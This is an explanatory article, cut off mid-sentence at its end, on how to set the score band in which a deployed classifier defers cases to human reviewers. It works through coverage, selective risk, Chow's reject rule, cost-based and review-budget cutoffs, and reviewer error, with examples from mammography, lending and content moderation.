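# Setting the band of cases that a deployed classifier must defer to people

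## What a deferral band is

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It may sort mammograms by whether they show cancer, loan applications by whether the borrower will default, or social media posts by whether they break the rules. Many organizations let the classifier decide only the cases that look clear and have a person decide the uncertain ones in the middle. That middle range is the deferral band. Its edges determine how many cases people have to review and how many mistakes go out unreviewed, so it matters who sets them and how.

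Doctors use the same arrangement with ordinary laboratory tests. *The two cut‐offs approach for plasma p‐tau217 in detecting Alzheimer's disease* sorts patients by the concentration of a protein in their blood. In one version, a result below 0.185 picograms per milliliter counts as normal, a result above 0.516 counts as abnormal, and anything in between is in a "gray zone". *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* explains that when doctors use several tests in sequence, a score in the uncertain range leads to further testing, much as a case in a deferral band goes to a person for judgment.

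### Scores and cutoffs

The classifier gives each case a score, here a number between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the case is more likely to be positive. A positive case is one that has what the organization is looking for, such as cancer, a default or a violation. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases scored 0.10 turn out positive. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state this property in terms of confidence, requiring that a fraction *t* of the predictions a model makes with confidence *t* be correct. With two classes, a calibrated score of 0.10 amounts to a prediction of "negative" with confidence 0.90.

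Two cutoffs turn scores into decisions. Without a reviewer, the system clears a case as "negative" if its score is below the lower cutoff and flags it as "positive" if its score is above the upper one. A reviewer, such as a radiologist, an underwriter or a content moderator, decides the cases in between. A false negative is a positive case that ends up cleared, such as a missed cancer. A false positive is a negative case that ends up flagged, such as an application from someone who would have repaid the loan. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the process flags.

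### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a classifier with calibrated scores has 10,000 cases to sort. It gives 7,000 of them a score of 0.01, 2,000 a score of 0.10, 700 a score of 0.40 and 300 a score of 0.95. Real scores spread over the whole range, but four values keep the arithmetic short. Because the scores are calibrated, multiplying each group's size by its score gives the number of positives in it: 70, 200, 280 and 285, or 835 in all.

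With a lower cutoff of 0.05 and an upper cutoff of 0.90, the system clears 7,000 of the 10,000 cases, flags 300 and leaves 2,700 to people. Coverage, the share of all cases that the system decides without a person, is 7,300/10,000, or 73%. The cleared cases include 70 positives and the flagged cases include 15 negatives, so selective risk, the error rate among the cases the system decides, is 85/7,300, or about 1.2%. The false omission rate, the share of cleared cases that are positive, is 70/7,000, or 1%.

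That 1% can make the misses seem less serious than they are. Positives are rare, and the 70 that were cleared are more than 8% of the total. Reviewers never see them, so even if the reviewers made no mistakes on their 2,700 cases, the sensitivity of the whole arrangement could not exceed 765/835, about 92%.

### Coverage against selective risk

Moving the cutoffs apart sends more cases to people and, in the usual run of things, leaves the system with a lower error rate on what remains. For the same 10,000 cases:

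| Cutoffs | Cases sent to people | Coverage | Positives cleared | Negatives flagged | Selective risk | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 0.50, no band | 0 | 100% | 550 | 15 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.20 and 0.90 | 700 | 93% | 270 | 15 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.05 and 0.90 | 2,700 | 73% | 70 | 15 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 and 0.99 | 3,000 | 70% | 70 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

As the band widens, people have to read more cases for each error removed. Deferring the first 700 cases removes 280 of the system's errors, one for every 2.5 cases that a person reads. Deferring the next 2,000 removes 200 errors, one for every ten cases, and deferring the 300 highest-scoring cases removes 15, one for every twenty. If people also read the 7,000 low-scoring cases, they would find one positive for every 100 cases.

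El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave this exchange its formal shape and named it the risk-coverage trade-off. They pair an ordinary classifier *f* with a selection function *g*, which equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it does not. (They also allow values in between, for systems that abstain at random.) Coverage is the average of *g* over all cases, and risk is the average loss on the accepted cases:

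coverage = E[*g*(X)]

selective risk = E[loss(*f*(X), Y) · *g*(X)] / coverage

A deferral band is the simple case in which *g* is 0 between the cutoffs and 1 outside them. Letting a classifier decline cases is a much older idea, which El-Yaniv and Wiener trace to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Those papers are the source of Chow's rule, which derives the cutoffs from the penalties assigned to errors and to deferral. Widening the band until no errors remain may mean deferring every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, even for problems a perfect classifier could solve, a learner limited to straight-line boundaries may have to decline every case to guarantee zero error. In the example, too, only full deferral brings the system's errors to zero, because each of the four groups contains some.

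Widening the band can also raise selective risk. Suppose a cautious manager keeps the upper cutoff at 0.90 but moves the lower one below 0.01, so that the system clears nothing. People now read 9,700 cases. The system decides only the 300 that score 0.95 and gets 15 of them wrong. Selective risk rises from 1.2% to 5% because the manager has removed the cases on which the system was 99% reliable and left those on which it is 95% reliable. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this. A stricter confidence cutoff never reduces accuracy if and only if, wherever the cutoff moves, the system is on average no more accurate on the cases removed than on those kept. Calibrated scores meet this condition as long as the band takes in the least confident cases first, as it does in the table, but real scores may not. In Doku's tests on film ratings, a confidence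 measure based on the number of past observations did no better than abstaining at random once the data had shifted over time.

The cautious manager could fairly object that what matters is the number of unreviewed mistakes, which fell from 85 to 15. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, measure this with generalized risk, which divides the undetected, or "silent", errors by all incoming cases. It falls from 0.85% to 0.15% under the manager's change. A hospital needs generalized risk if it wants to know how many silent mistakes it makes per 10,000 patients. Selective risk is more useful to a patient whose scan the system has already cleared or flagged, because it is closer to how often such decisions are wrong.

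Calibration lets an organization forecast its errors from the scores, but it does little to reduce them, since that depends on how well the scores rank the cases. If the classifier had scored the same four groups 0.02, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.97, cutoffs at 0.05 and 0.90 would defer the same 2,700 cases and produce the same 85 errors, but anyone relying on the scores would predict 140 missed positives instead of 70. Rabanser and Papernot show that any recalibration that keeps the order of the confidence scores leaves the accepted cases unchanged at a given coverage. In their experiments on a standard set of small images, a common recalibration method improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks changed the order and helped more. Recalibration can still move cases across a cutoff if nobody adjusts the cutoff to match. If the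 7,000 lowest-scoring cases had scored 0.06, a lower cutoff of 0.05 would have sent all of them to a person.

### Ambiguity and novelty

So far, the classifier has deferred cases because they lie between the classes. Of the 700 cases scored 0.40, 280 are positive and 420 are negative, and the score does not distinguish them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, uses the term "ambiguity" for this. Ambiguity can arise because the available data do not determine the answer, or because the chosen type of model is too simple to capture the real pattern. More training examples of the same sort would not fix either problem.

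The other reason is novelty, meaning that the case resembles nothing in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes, including broken sensors, deliberate attempts to fool the classifier, and drift. Drift is a change in the inputs, equipment or population that makes the same cutoff produce different results. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) mentions a medical system with a separate check that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

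A score band catches ambiguous cases reasonably well but novel ones badly. Most classifiers learn only how to tell the classes apart, not what an ordinary case looks like, so, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, their output cannot show that a case is unusual. An unusual case far from the boundary between the classes gets an extreme score, not a middling one. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, almost always give high confidence to inputs far from their training data.

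An unfamiliar case may not look odd. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to sort images into broad categories such as dogs and fungi, then tested them on kinds of dog and fungus left out of training. One network's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Confidence fell much further when the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded familiar images until accuracy had dropped by the same amount. A confidence cutoff that would defer 5% of the familiar images to people would defer only 12% to 16% of the unfamiliar ones on three datasets, and 6% on a fourth. These networks were trained from scratch, and starting from a network with broader prior training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known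 Unknowns* (2026) similarly reports that methods built on a single score repeatedly accept unknown classes that resemble known ones.

In the example, a rare cancer that was missing from the training data may well score 0.01 and be among the 7,000 cases the system clears. Widening the band a little would not catch it. An organization that worries about such cases needs a separate test of whether a case resembles the training data, or a person to review a sample of the cases the system clears.

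### What happens to a deferred case

"Deferring" a case to a person can mean several things. The simplest is full hand-over, in which the reviewer decides the case afresh. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) sets out such a procedure for lenders that sell their mortgages to the company. If its automated system returns "Refer with Caution", the company will not buy the loan on the basis of that assessment, but the result is not a refusal. The lender checks the data for mistakes, looks for circumstances that the system could not know about, and may resubmit the application. If the result stands, the lender may underwrite the loan manually where the loan type allows it.

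In other settings, a person reviews every case, and the score decides whether a second person does too. Many breast screening programs, for example, use double reading, in which two radiologists independently read the same mammogram. A system that drops the second reading for low-scoring mammograms saves a lot of work, but its coverage in the strict sense is zero because a person still decides every case. Coverage figures from the two setups are therefore not comparable.

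Deferral can also mean a place in a queue, where a score inside the band makes a post eligible for human review but does not guarantee it. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, write that Facebook's systems may remove a post when they rate a violation as nearly certain, and rank less certain cases for reviewers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, names severity, the speed at which a post is spreading and the likelihood of a violation as the main factors in that ranking. A harmless-looking post with a middling score may therefore wait a long time. King and Gotimer acknowledged that their teams would become less likely to review less severe reports about posts that few people see.

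The weakest form is review on appeal, in which the system decides every case and a person reviews a decision only if somebody objects. The 15 people whom the system wrongly flags in the example have a reason to object, but most of the 70 positives it clears will not. A borrower who will default does not protest against getting the loan, and a patient with a missed cancer does not know there is anything to protest.

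These forms differ in how much the reviewer knows and how much time the reviewer has. Research on learning to defer accounts for the reviewer's knowledge by modeling the person who receives the case, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) do in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, whereas a plain score band uses only the classifier's uncertainty.

Many bands have only one edge. In a rule-out arrangement, the system clears low-scoring cases without human review and sends everything else to reviewers, however high the score. The last row of the table shows the effect, because its upper cutoff of 0.99 is above every score in the example. Compared with the band from 0.05 to 0.90, people read 300 more cases, and the system no longer flags anyone by mistake. Where positives are rare and a positive decision leads to a biopsy or a refused loan, this precaution adds little work,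 which helps explain why one-sided bands are common. Fannie Mae's procedure has roughly this shape, with approval on one side and referral on the other. The process that King and Gotimer describe does the reverse: it automatically removes cases above an upper cutoff and puts the rest in a ranked queue. With an upper cutoff of 0.90 and no lower one, 9,700 of the example's 10,000 cases would be in that queue.

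## Setting the cutoffs from the costs of errors

The cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.90 in the example were arbitrary. An organization can instead choose cutoffs by assigning a cost to each kind of mistake and to a reviewer's time, then handling each case in whichever way has the lowest expected cost. A case goes to a person only if the review costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

### Chow's reject rule

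C. K. Chow worked out how to set these cutoffs for machines that read printed characters, in two papers that Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). In the first, from 1957, the designer gives a weight to every possible outcome, such as reading a 4 correctly, reading it as a 9, or declining to read it (a rejection). A mistake must weigh more than a rejection, and a rejection more than a correct reading. For each possible decision, the machine multiplies the weight of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. It then takes the decision with the lowest total.

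The 1970 paper covers the simpler case where all errors cost the same. The machine rejects a character, perhaps for "manual inspection", if the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − *t*, where *t* is the cost of a rejection on a scale where a correct reading costs 0 and an error costs 1. If an inspection costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine rejects any character it is less than 80% sure of. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as a pair of cutoffs, *c* and 1 − *c*, which are 0.2 and 0.8 in this example. With two classes, the machine rejects nothing once *t* passes 0.5, because the likelier class always has a probability of at least one half.

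Chow also proved that, at the edge of the band, each additional rejection prevents an average of *t* errors. If *t* is 0.2, the last five characters rejected would have produced one error on average. Inspecting five characters costs as much as one error, so widening the band further would cost more than it saved. This relation also lets an operator work out the error rate by counting rejections at a series of thresholds, without checking any answers, provided that the machine's probabilities are right.

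### Two cutoffs from three costs

Cutoffs placed symmetrically around 0.5 make little sense where a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up. Let a miss cost *M*, a false alarm *F* and a review *R*, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a case with a calibrated score *s*, the expected costs are:

clearing it = *sM*

flagging it = (1 − *s*)*F*

sending it to a reviewer who is always right = *R*

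Clearing is cheaper than reviewing as long as *sM* is less than *R*, and flagging is cheaper as long as (1 − *s*)*F* is less than *R*. That gives both edges of the band:

lower cutoff = *R*/*M*

upper cutoff = 1 − *R*/*F*

With *M* = 100, *F* = 10 and *R* = 1, the band runs from 0.01 to 0.90. At the lower edge, a hundred reviews cost 100 and find one positive on average, which saves 100. Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the unit could be dollars, minutes or anything else.

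The two edges meet and the band disappears when the cost of a review, *R*, reaches *MF*/(*M* + *F*), or about 9.1 with these costs. The classifier then uses a single cutoff at *F*/(*M* + *F*), or about 0.09, where clearing and flagging cost the same.

The derivation treats the score as a probability, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities are wrong. However, the probabilities only need to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of a cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with *c* at 0.2, it makes no difference whether a case has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96. Even this accuracy is difficult to achieve when the lower cutoff is 0.01. A thousand cases at that score contain only about ten positives, so an organization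 needs many confirmed outcomes before it can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose that reviewers miss a share *m* of the positives they see and wrongly flag a share *f* of the negatives. Sending a case to one of them costs *R* + *smM* + (1 − *s*)*fF*. Setting this equal to the cost of clearing, and then to the cost of flagging, gives:

lower cutoff = (*R* + *fF*) / ((1 − *m*)*M* + *fF*)

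upper cutoff = 1 − (*R* + *mM*) / ((1 − *f*)*F* + *mM*)

If reviewers miss 20% of positives and wrongly flag 5% of negatives, the band shrinks from 0.01–0.90 to 0.019–0.29. The lower edge hardly moves, but the upper one collapses. The expected cost per case, for the four scores in the example, shows why:

| Score | Clear | Flag | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with *m* = 0.2, *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
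| 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.40 | 40.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.95 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

A high-scoring case is probably positive, so a reviewer's most likely mistake is to clear it wrongly, which is the more costly error. At a score of 0.95, the reviewer has a 19% chance of wrongly clearing a positive, at a cost of 100, while trying to prevent a false alarm that has a 5% chance of occurring and would cost 10. Review does more harm than good even at a score of 0.40.

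With these reviewers, the total cost for all 10,000 cases is 20,560 using the old band from 0.05 to 0.90, and 18,250 using the band from 0.019 to 0.29. With no reviewers and a single cutoff at 0.09, the total would be 29,350, so fallible reviewers are still well worth having for the 2,000 cases scored 0.10.

With the lower-cost band, the system now flags all 700 cases scored 0.40 without human review, and 420 of them are negative. In breast screening, that might mean recalling 420 women for further tests, which may be acceptable. If flagging means refusing a loan or deleting a post, *F* has to include the wrong of doing that to 420 people without anyone looking at their cases, and 10 may be far too low.

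The formulas also assume that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate whatever the score. A radiologist who knows that the system gave a mammogram 0.90 may examine it more carefully, or may just agree with the system. If reviewers missed 2% of positives instead of 20%, the upper cutoff would return to 0.74. An organization that uses one average miss rate for the whole band could therefore set the upper cutoff much too high or too low.

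Reviewer error also lowers the value of *R* at which the band vanishes. The band is not worth having once *R* reaches (1 − *m* − *f*) × *MF*/(*M* + *F*), which is about 6.8 here, down from 9.1. If *m* and *f* add up to 1, the reviewer does no better than chance, and the band is not worth having even if reviews are free.

### Testing and treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors have had the same formulas since 1980, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published them for diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains the two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

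Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write both thresholds in terms of the benefit of treating a sick patient, the harm of treating a healthy one, and the cost and harm of the test. With these replaced by *M*, *F* and *R*, and the test by the reviewer, their equations match the cutoffs above term for term. Their analysis also explains why there is sometimes no band. A test is most valuable where the doctor would otherwise be undecided about treatment, and its value falls linearly on either side. If its value at that peak does not exceed its cost and harm, testing is never worthwhile.

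Medical papers discuss more openly than most machine learning papers how the costs of errors differ from case to case. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but will want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so the threshold can move as a patient gets better or worse. A classifier with one pair of cutoffs for everybody does not account for these differences. Böttcher and Felder let the cost ratio vary between patients along with the probability of disease, and a deployed system could do the same if it recorded how much harm a miss would do in each case.

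### Net benefit

Net benefit analysis uses the same cost ratio to compare cutoffs. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it to medicine in 2006, drawing on a formula that Charles Sanders Peirce had published in 1884 for judging tornado forecasts. For *n* cases and a threshold probability *p*, which equals *F*/(*M* + *F*), it is:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

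The last factor is *F*/*M*, the exchange rate between false alarms and misses. In the example it is 0.1, so ten false alarms cancel out one positive found. Flagging every case scored 0.10 or higher finds 765 positives and raises 2,235 false alarms, for a net 541.5 positives per 10,000 cases. Flagging only cases scored 0.40 or higher finds 565 positives and raises 435 false alarms, for a net 521.5. The lower cutoff is slightly better at this exchange rate, but it would be worse if a miss counted as much as only eight false alarms.

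The standard formula does not account for reviewers' time. Böttcher and Felder subtract the cost and harm of each test, and the time spent on each review can be subtracted in the same way for a deferral band. The band from 0.019 to 0.29 finds 725 positives, with 525 false alarms and 2,000 reviews. After subtracting the weighted false alarms and 0.01 of a positive per review, the net is 652.5 positives, well above the net for either single cutoff.

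### The cost ratio inside Youden's index

Many researchers who would rather not name any costs choose the cutoff that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. (Specificity is the share of negatives that the process leaves unflagged.) The index looks neutral because both halves count equally. Youden himself wrote that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", a claim that Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows to be true only when half of all cases are positive. In general, maximizing the index is the same as minimizing total cost with this ratio:

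*M*/*F* = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive. If the prevalence of breast cancer is 0.76%, 76 of 10,000 women have it. One percentage point of sensitivity then corresponds to less than one woman with cancer, and one percentage point of specificity to 99 women without it. Counting the two points as equal therefore treats one missed cancer as being as bad as about 131 false alarms. At a prevalence of 25%, one miss counts as much as three false alarms, and at 75%, one false alarm counts as much as three misses.

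With calibrated scores, the index flags everybody whose score is above the prevalence, meaning everybody at above-average risk. Smits accepts that a health system screening for a rare disease might want this policy, since a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor. But the ratio of the weights the index gives to missed cases and false alarms depends on the prevalence, however harmful anyone thinks those errors are. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, so the index gives less weight to missing a man's cancer than a woman's, and Smits doubts that any oncologist would. The index also yields a single cutoff, so it cannot set a deferral band.

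Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, compared Youden's cutoffs with cutoffs based on net benefit, using mammograms from 663,606 women in Moscow and three AI systems in seven versions. Switching to the net-benefit cutoffs raised average sensitivity from 64% to 87% and lowered average specificity from 80% to 49%. The abstract reports a threefold reduction in false positives, but the results show a large increase. The comparison is a weaker test of net benefit than the title suggests, because the researchers changed the formula. They replaced false positives with true negatives, built a second formula from the two kinds of error, and put the cutoff where the two curves crossed. Specificity was between 48% and 51% for all seven versions, although the systems differed in accuracy. Cutoffs that actually balanced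 the costs of errors would probably have been more spread out.

The study counted as positive the 2.9% of mammograms that radiologists had rated suspicious, without confirming that they showed cancer. Per 10,000 women, the new cutoffs catch about 67 more positives and raise about 3,000 more false alarms, or about 45 for each additional positive. The change is therefore worthwhile only if missing a positive does more harm than 45 false alarms.

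Pamova and colleagues put the cost of a false alarm at no more than 4,886 rubles (about $60), and the cost of treatment at 305,131 rubles at stage 1, 425,564 at stage 2 and 553,038 at stage 3. If a miss means treating the cancer at stage 3 instead of stage 1, the extra treatment costs as much as 51 false alarms. But 2,957 of those 4,886 rubles pay for the screening itself, which the clinic has spent whatever the result. Leaving that out raises the ratio to 129. If the cancer only reaches stage 2, the ratio is 25 with the screening included and 62 without it. The same prices therefore give ratios from 25 to 129, depending on these assumptions, and none of the ratios includes the value of a woman's life.

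### A benchmark that prices reviews

Most experiments on abstaining classifiers leave out the reviewer's cost and mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) included both in tests on 15 public datasets, ranging from credit card fraud to truck failures. The tests used conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one at a chosen rate, here 90% for each class separately. The system decides a case if the set holds exactly one label and sends the rest to a person.

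With costs of 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, the average cost per case was 0.313 with a deferral band, 0.510 with a single cutoff tuned to the same costs, and 0.682 with the usual cutoff of 0.5. The band's savings over the tuned cutoff ranged from 14% on credit card defaults to 65% on truck failures. The savings lasted as long as reviewers got fewer than 18% of cases wrong. This is close to the limit given by the formulas, in which the band vanishes at these costs when reviewers err on 22.5% of both positives and negatives.

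Singh and colleagues' cost figures need some caution. They report that the method deferred 71.9% of cases on average. At 0.5 per review, those reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, which is more than the reported total. They also report that reviews remain worthwhile up to a price of 4.35 when a miss costs 50, but this holds only in comparison with their single cutoff. A false alarm still costs 1, so if a review costs more than 1, it would be cheaper to flag every deferred case without looking at it. They also did not test the two cutoffs, 0.05 and 0.50, that Chow's approach gives for their main prices. The competing method that deferred a band of cases used one confidence cutoff for both classes, which ignores the difference in cost between a miss and a false alarm. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence for pricing reviews, but only weak evidence for preferring conformal sets to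 two cost-based cutoffs.

### Whether anyone knows the costs

Setting cutoffs this way requires error costs that people may not know. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that cost information "is usually unknown in practical applications". Medical researchers have worked on treatment thresholds for half a century, yet *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on how to determine one, and notes that clinicians and informed patients weigh the same risks differently. The harm from silencing a post is even harder to estimate, since it falls on the post's writer and on readers who never learn that it existed.

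Smits replies that any cutoff somebody chooses is the best one for some cost ratio, so people who refuse to name a ratio still imply one. The same is true of a band. If reviewers are always right, cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.90 are optimal when a miss is as bad as 20 reviews and a false alarm is as bad as 10. A hospital that adopted them for mammograms would be treating a missed cancer as only twice as bad as a false alarm. Under the same assumption, a platform that deletes posts without review above 0.95 is treating a wrongly deleted post as being as bad as 20 reviews.

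Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, worked backward from radiologists' decisions in a large American screening trial to estimate the value of detecting a cancer relative to avoiding a false alarm. If the radiologists struck the best balance they could, they valued a detected cancer as much as about 162 avoided false alarms. Other reasonable calculations gave values from 66 to 227. At the trial's prevalence of 0.59%, Youden's index implies a value of 168, which in this one setting happens to be close to the estimate from the radiologists' decisions.

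Dutch radiologists appear to use a very different ratio. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) had 21 of them rate their suspicion on a continuous scale during 40,829 ordinary readings, then calculated the effect of moving their threshold. Recommending recall for five more women per 1,000 would find 0.14 more cancers, with about 35 false alarms for each. Recommending it for five fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers and avoid about 18 false alarms for each. The radiologists' current threshold makes sense if missing a cancer is as bad as somewhere between 18 and 35 false alarms, a fraction of the American figure. Differences in method and length of follow-up between the two studies seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Van der Waal and colleagues call the choice of threshold "a matter of policy".

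The reply is right that every cutoff implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors, but that does not mean anyone believes in the ratio. Radiologists in the Dutch program, for example, may be keeping to its target for how many women to recall without any view on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall. Working out the implied ratio can expose a cutoff that nobody would defend once they saw the ratio, but it cannot show what the ratio should be.

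The reply also fails for some bands when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the reviewers who miss 20% of positives and wrongly flag 5% of negatives are given the band from 0.05 to 0.90. A case scored 0.90 that they clear still has a 65% chance of being positive, while a case scored 0.05 that they flag has only a 46% chance. No set of costs can justify clearing the first and flagging the second. An organization can detect this problem and narrow its band without agreeing on any costs.

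Smits also says that a rough idea of which error is worse is enough, but whether it is depends on how the cases' scores are distributed. Suppose reviewers are perfect, a false alarm costs 10 and a review costs 1. If a miss costs 50, the lower cutoff is 0.02, and people read 2,700 of the example's 10,000 cases. If a miss costs 200, the cutoff is 0.005, and they read 9,700. When positives are rare, most cases tend to have low scores, as they do here, so a seemingly minor disagreement about the cost of a miss can decide whether people read about a quarter of the cases or nearly all of them. Running the calculation with the lowest and highest costs that anyone in the organization will defend shows how many cases the disagreement affects.

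## Setting the cutoffs from the number of cases people can review

An organization that can't say what a review costs usually still knows how many reviews its staff can do. It can set both cutoffs from that number if it also has a figure for how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. *MOBA* (2019) describes an early version of this method by Pietraszek, which chooses the two cutoffs under a cap on the share of cases the classifier leaves undecided.

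### Ranking cases by the loss a review averts

Left alone, the system would handle each case in the cheaper of two ways, by clearing it or by flagging it. A reviewer who is always right removes the expected cost of that choice, so for a case with score *s*:

loss averted = the smaller of *sM* and (1 − *s*)*F*

As before, *M* is the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The organization uses them to calculate the expected cost of letting the classifier decide each case. It then sends cases to reviewers, starting with the highest expected cost, until it reaches the number they can review. The cutoffs are the scores at which it stops.

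For the 10,000 cases in the example, the ranking depends heavily on the cost ratio:

| Score | Cases | Loss averted if *M* = 10, *F* = 10 | Loss averted if *M* = 100, *F* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.40 | 700 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose people can review 1,000 cases. If all errors cost the same, reviewers get the 700 cases scored 0.40 and 300 of those scored 0.10. They prevent 310 of the 565 errors that the system would make on its own.

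If a miss counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, all 1,000 reviews go to the group scored 0.10 and none to the group scored 0.40. The system would flag both groups, wrongly in 90% of cases in the first and 60% in the second, so reviewing a case scored 0.10 is more likely to prevent a false alarm. Although misses have been given more weight, reviewers catch no additional positives. They release 900 people whom the system would have flagged by mistake.

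Both budgets run out partway through a group of tied cases, and the simplest solution is to choose at random within that group. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) also uses a randomized rule to get the best possible result under a cap on the abstention rate. Real scores rarely produce ties this large, so the problem is usually small.

Muric and Minton (2026) show in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* that when false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best use of a fixed budget is to review the cases with scores closest to 0.5, however the scores are distributed. This is because the value of reviewing a case with score *s* is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, which is highest at 0.5. The result does not carry over to other goals, such as maximizing F1, a common measure that combines sensitivity with the share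 of flagged cases that are positive. For F1, the best single cutoff is at or below 0.5, and the band moves with it.

Muric and Minton's simulations always put the lower cutoff at or below 0.5 and the upper one at or above it. That works when both kinds of error are equally bad, but it would rule out the best band in the example where misses are worse than false positives, because that band lies entirely below 0.5. The simulations also show how quickly the benefit of reviewing more cases shrinks. For their own record-matching system, they estimate an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. They had no verified answers for those pairs, so the figure is a forecast that assumes calibrated scores and perfect reviewers.

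### The implicit price of a review

A limit on the number of reviews has the same effect as a fixed cost per review. If reviewing one case averts less loss than reviewing another would, swapping the two improves the result without adding reviews. Once no such swap remains, a single value of averted loss separates the reviewed cases from the rest, and that value plays the part of *R*, the cost of a review, in the formulas of the cost method. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* proves that the best classifier under a capped abstention rate is also the best one for some fixed cost of abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) brings both approaches, and a third that limits the error rate, into one framework.

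With *M* = 100 and *F* = 10, the loss averted by the last review gives these cutoffs when put into *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*F*:

| Reviews available | Loss averted by the last one | Cutoffs | Positives cleared by the system | Negatives flagged by the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.09 and 0.10 | 70 | 1,335 |
| 2,500 | 6.0 | 0.06 and 0.40 | 70 | 135 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 and 0.90 | 47 | 15 |

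The second column is useful for deciding staffing. If a review actually costs 1, an organization with 1,000 reviews would save a net 9 on each additional one, so it should probably hire. With 5,000 reviews, the last one saves only as much as it costs. Choosing the size of the team therefore implies a value for a review, even if the manager never states one.

The ranking needs a correction if reviewers make mistakes. With the fallible reviewers from the cost method, reviewing a case scored 0.40 does more harm than good. A team with 2,500 reviews should skip that group, even if this leaves some reviews unused and even though the group ranks second with perfect reviewers.

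### When reviews have to wait

So far we have assumed that all the cases arrive at once. In practice they arrive through the day, and a deferred case waits until a reviewer is free. A band that defers only as many cases as people can review in a month can still cause long delays on a Monday.

Facebook built a simulator to study this. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how the simulator replays past review jobs using the actual arrival times, review times, and reviewers' schedules and skills. Ordinary queueing formulas did not fit because volume and staffing keep changing and the harm from a post depends on how many people see it while it waits.

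One use was choosing thresholds for human checks on content that classifiers had detected. A post qualified for a check based on its type, its views so far and whether its violation score was below a threshold. To test a change of threshold, the team replayed the same period under the old and new thresholds and compared the number of extra jobs with the change in outcomes. As people checked a larger share of jobs, the rate of misclassified violations fell. The published curves come from simulated data with disguised scales, so they show how the procedure works but not where Facebook set its thresholds.

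A separate example about staffing shows why a small change in the band can matter so much. Facebook considered moving one queue of posts to reviewers in Texas:

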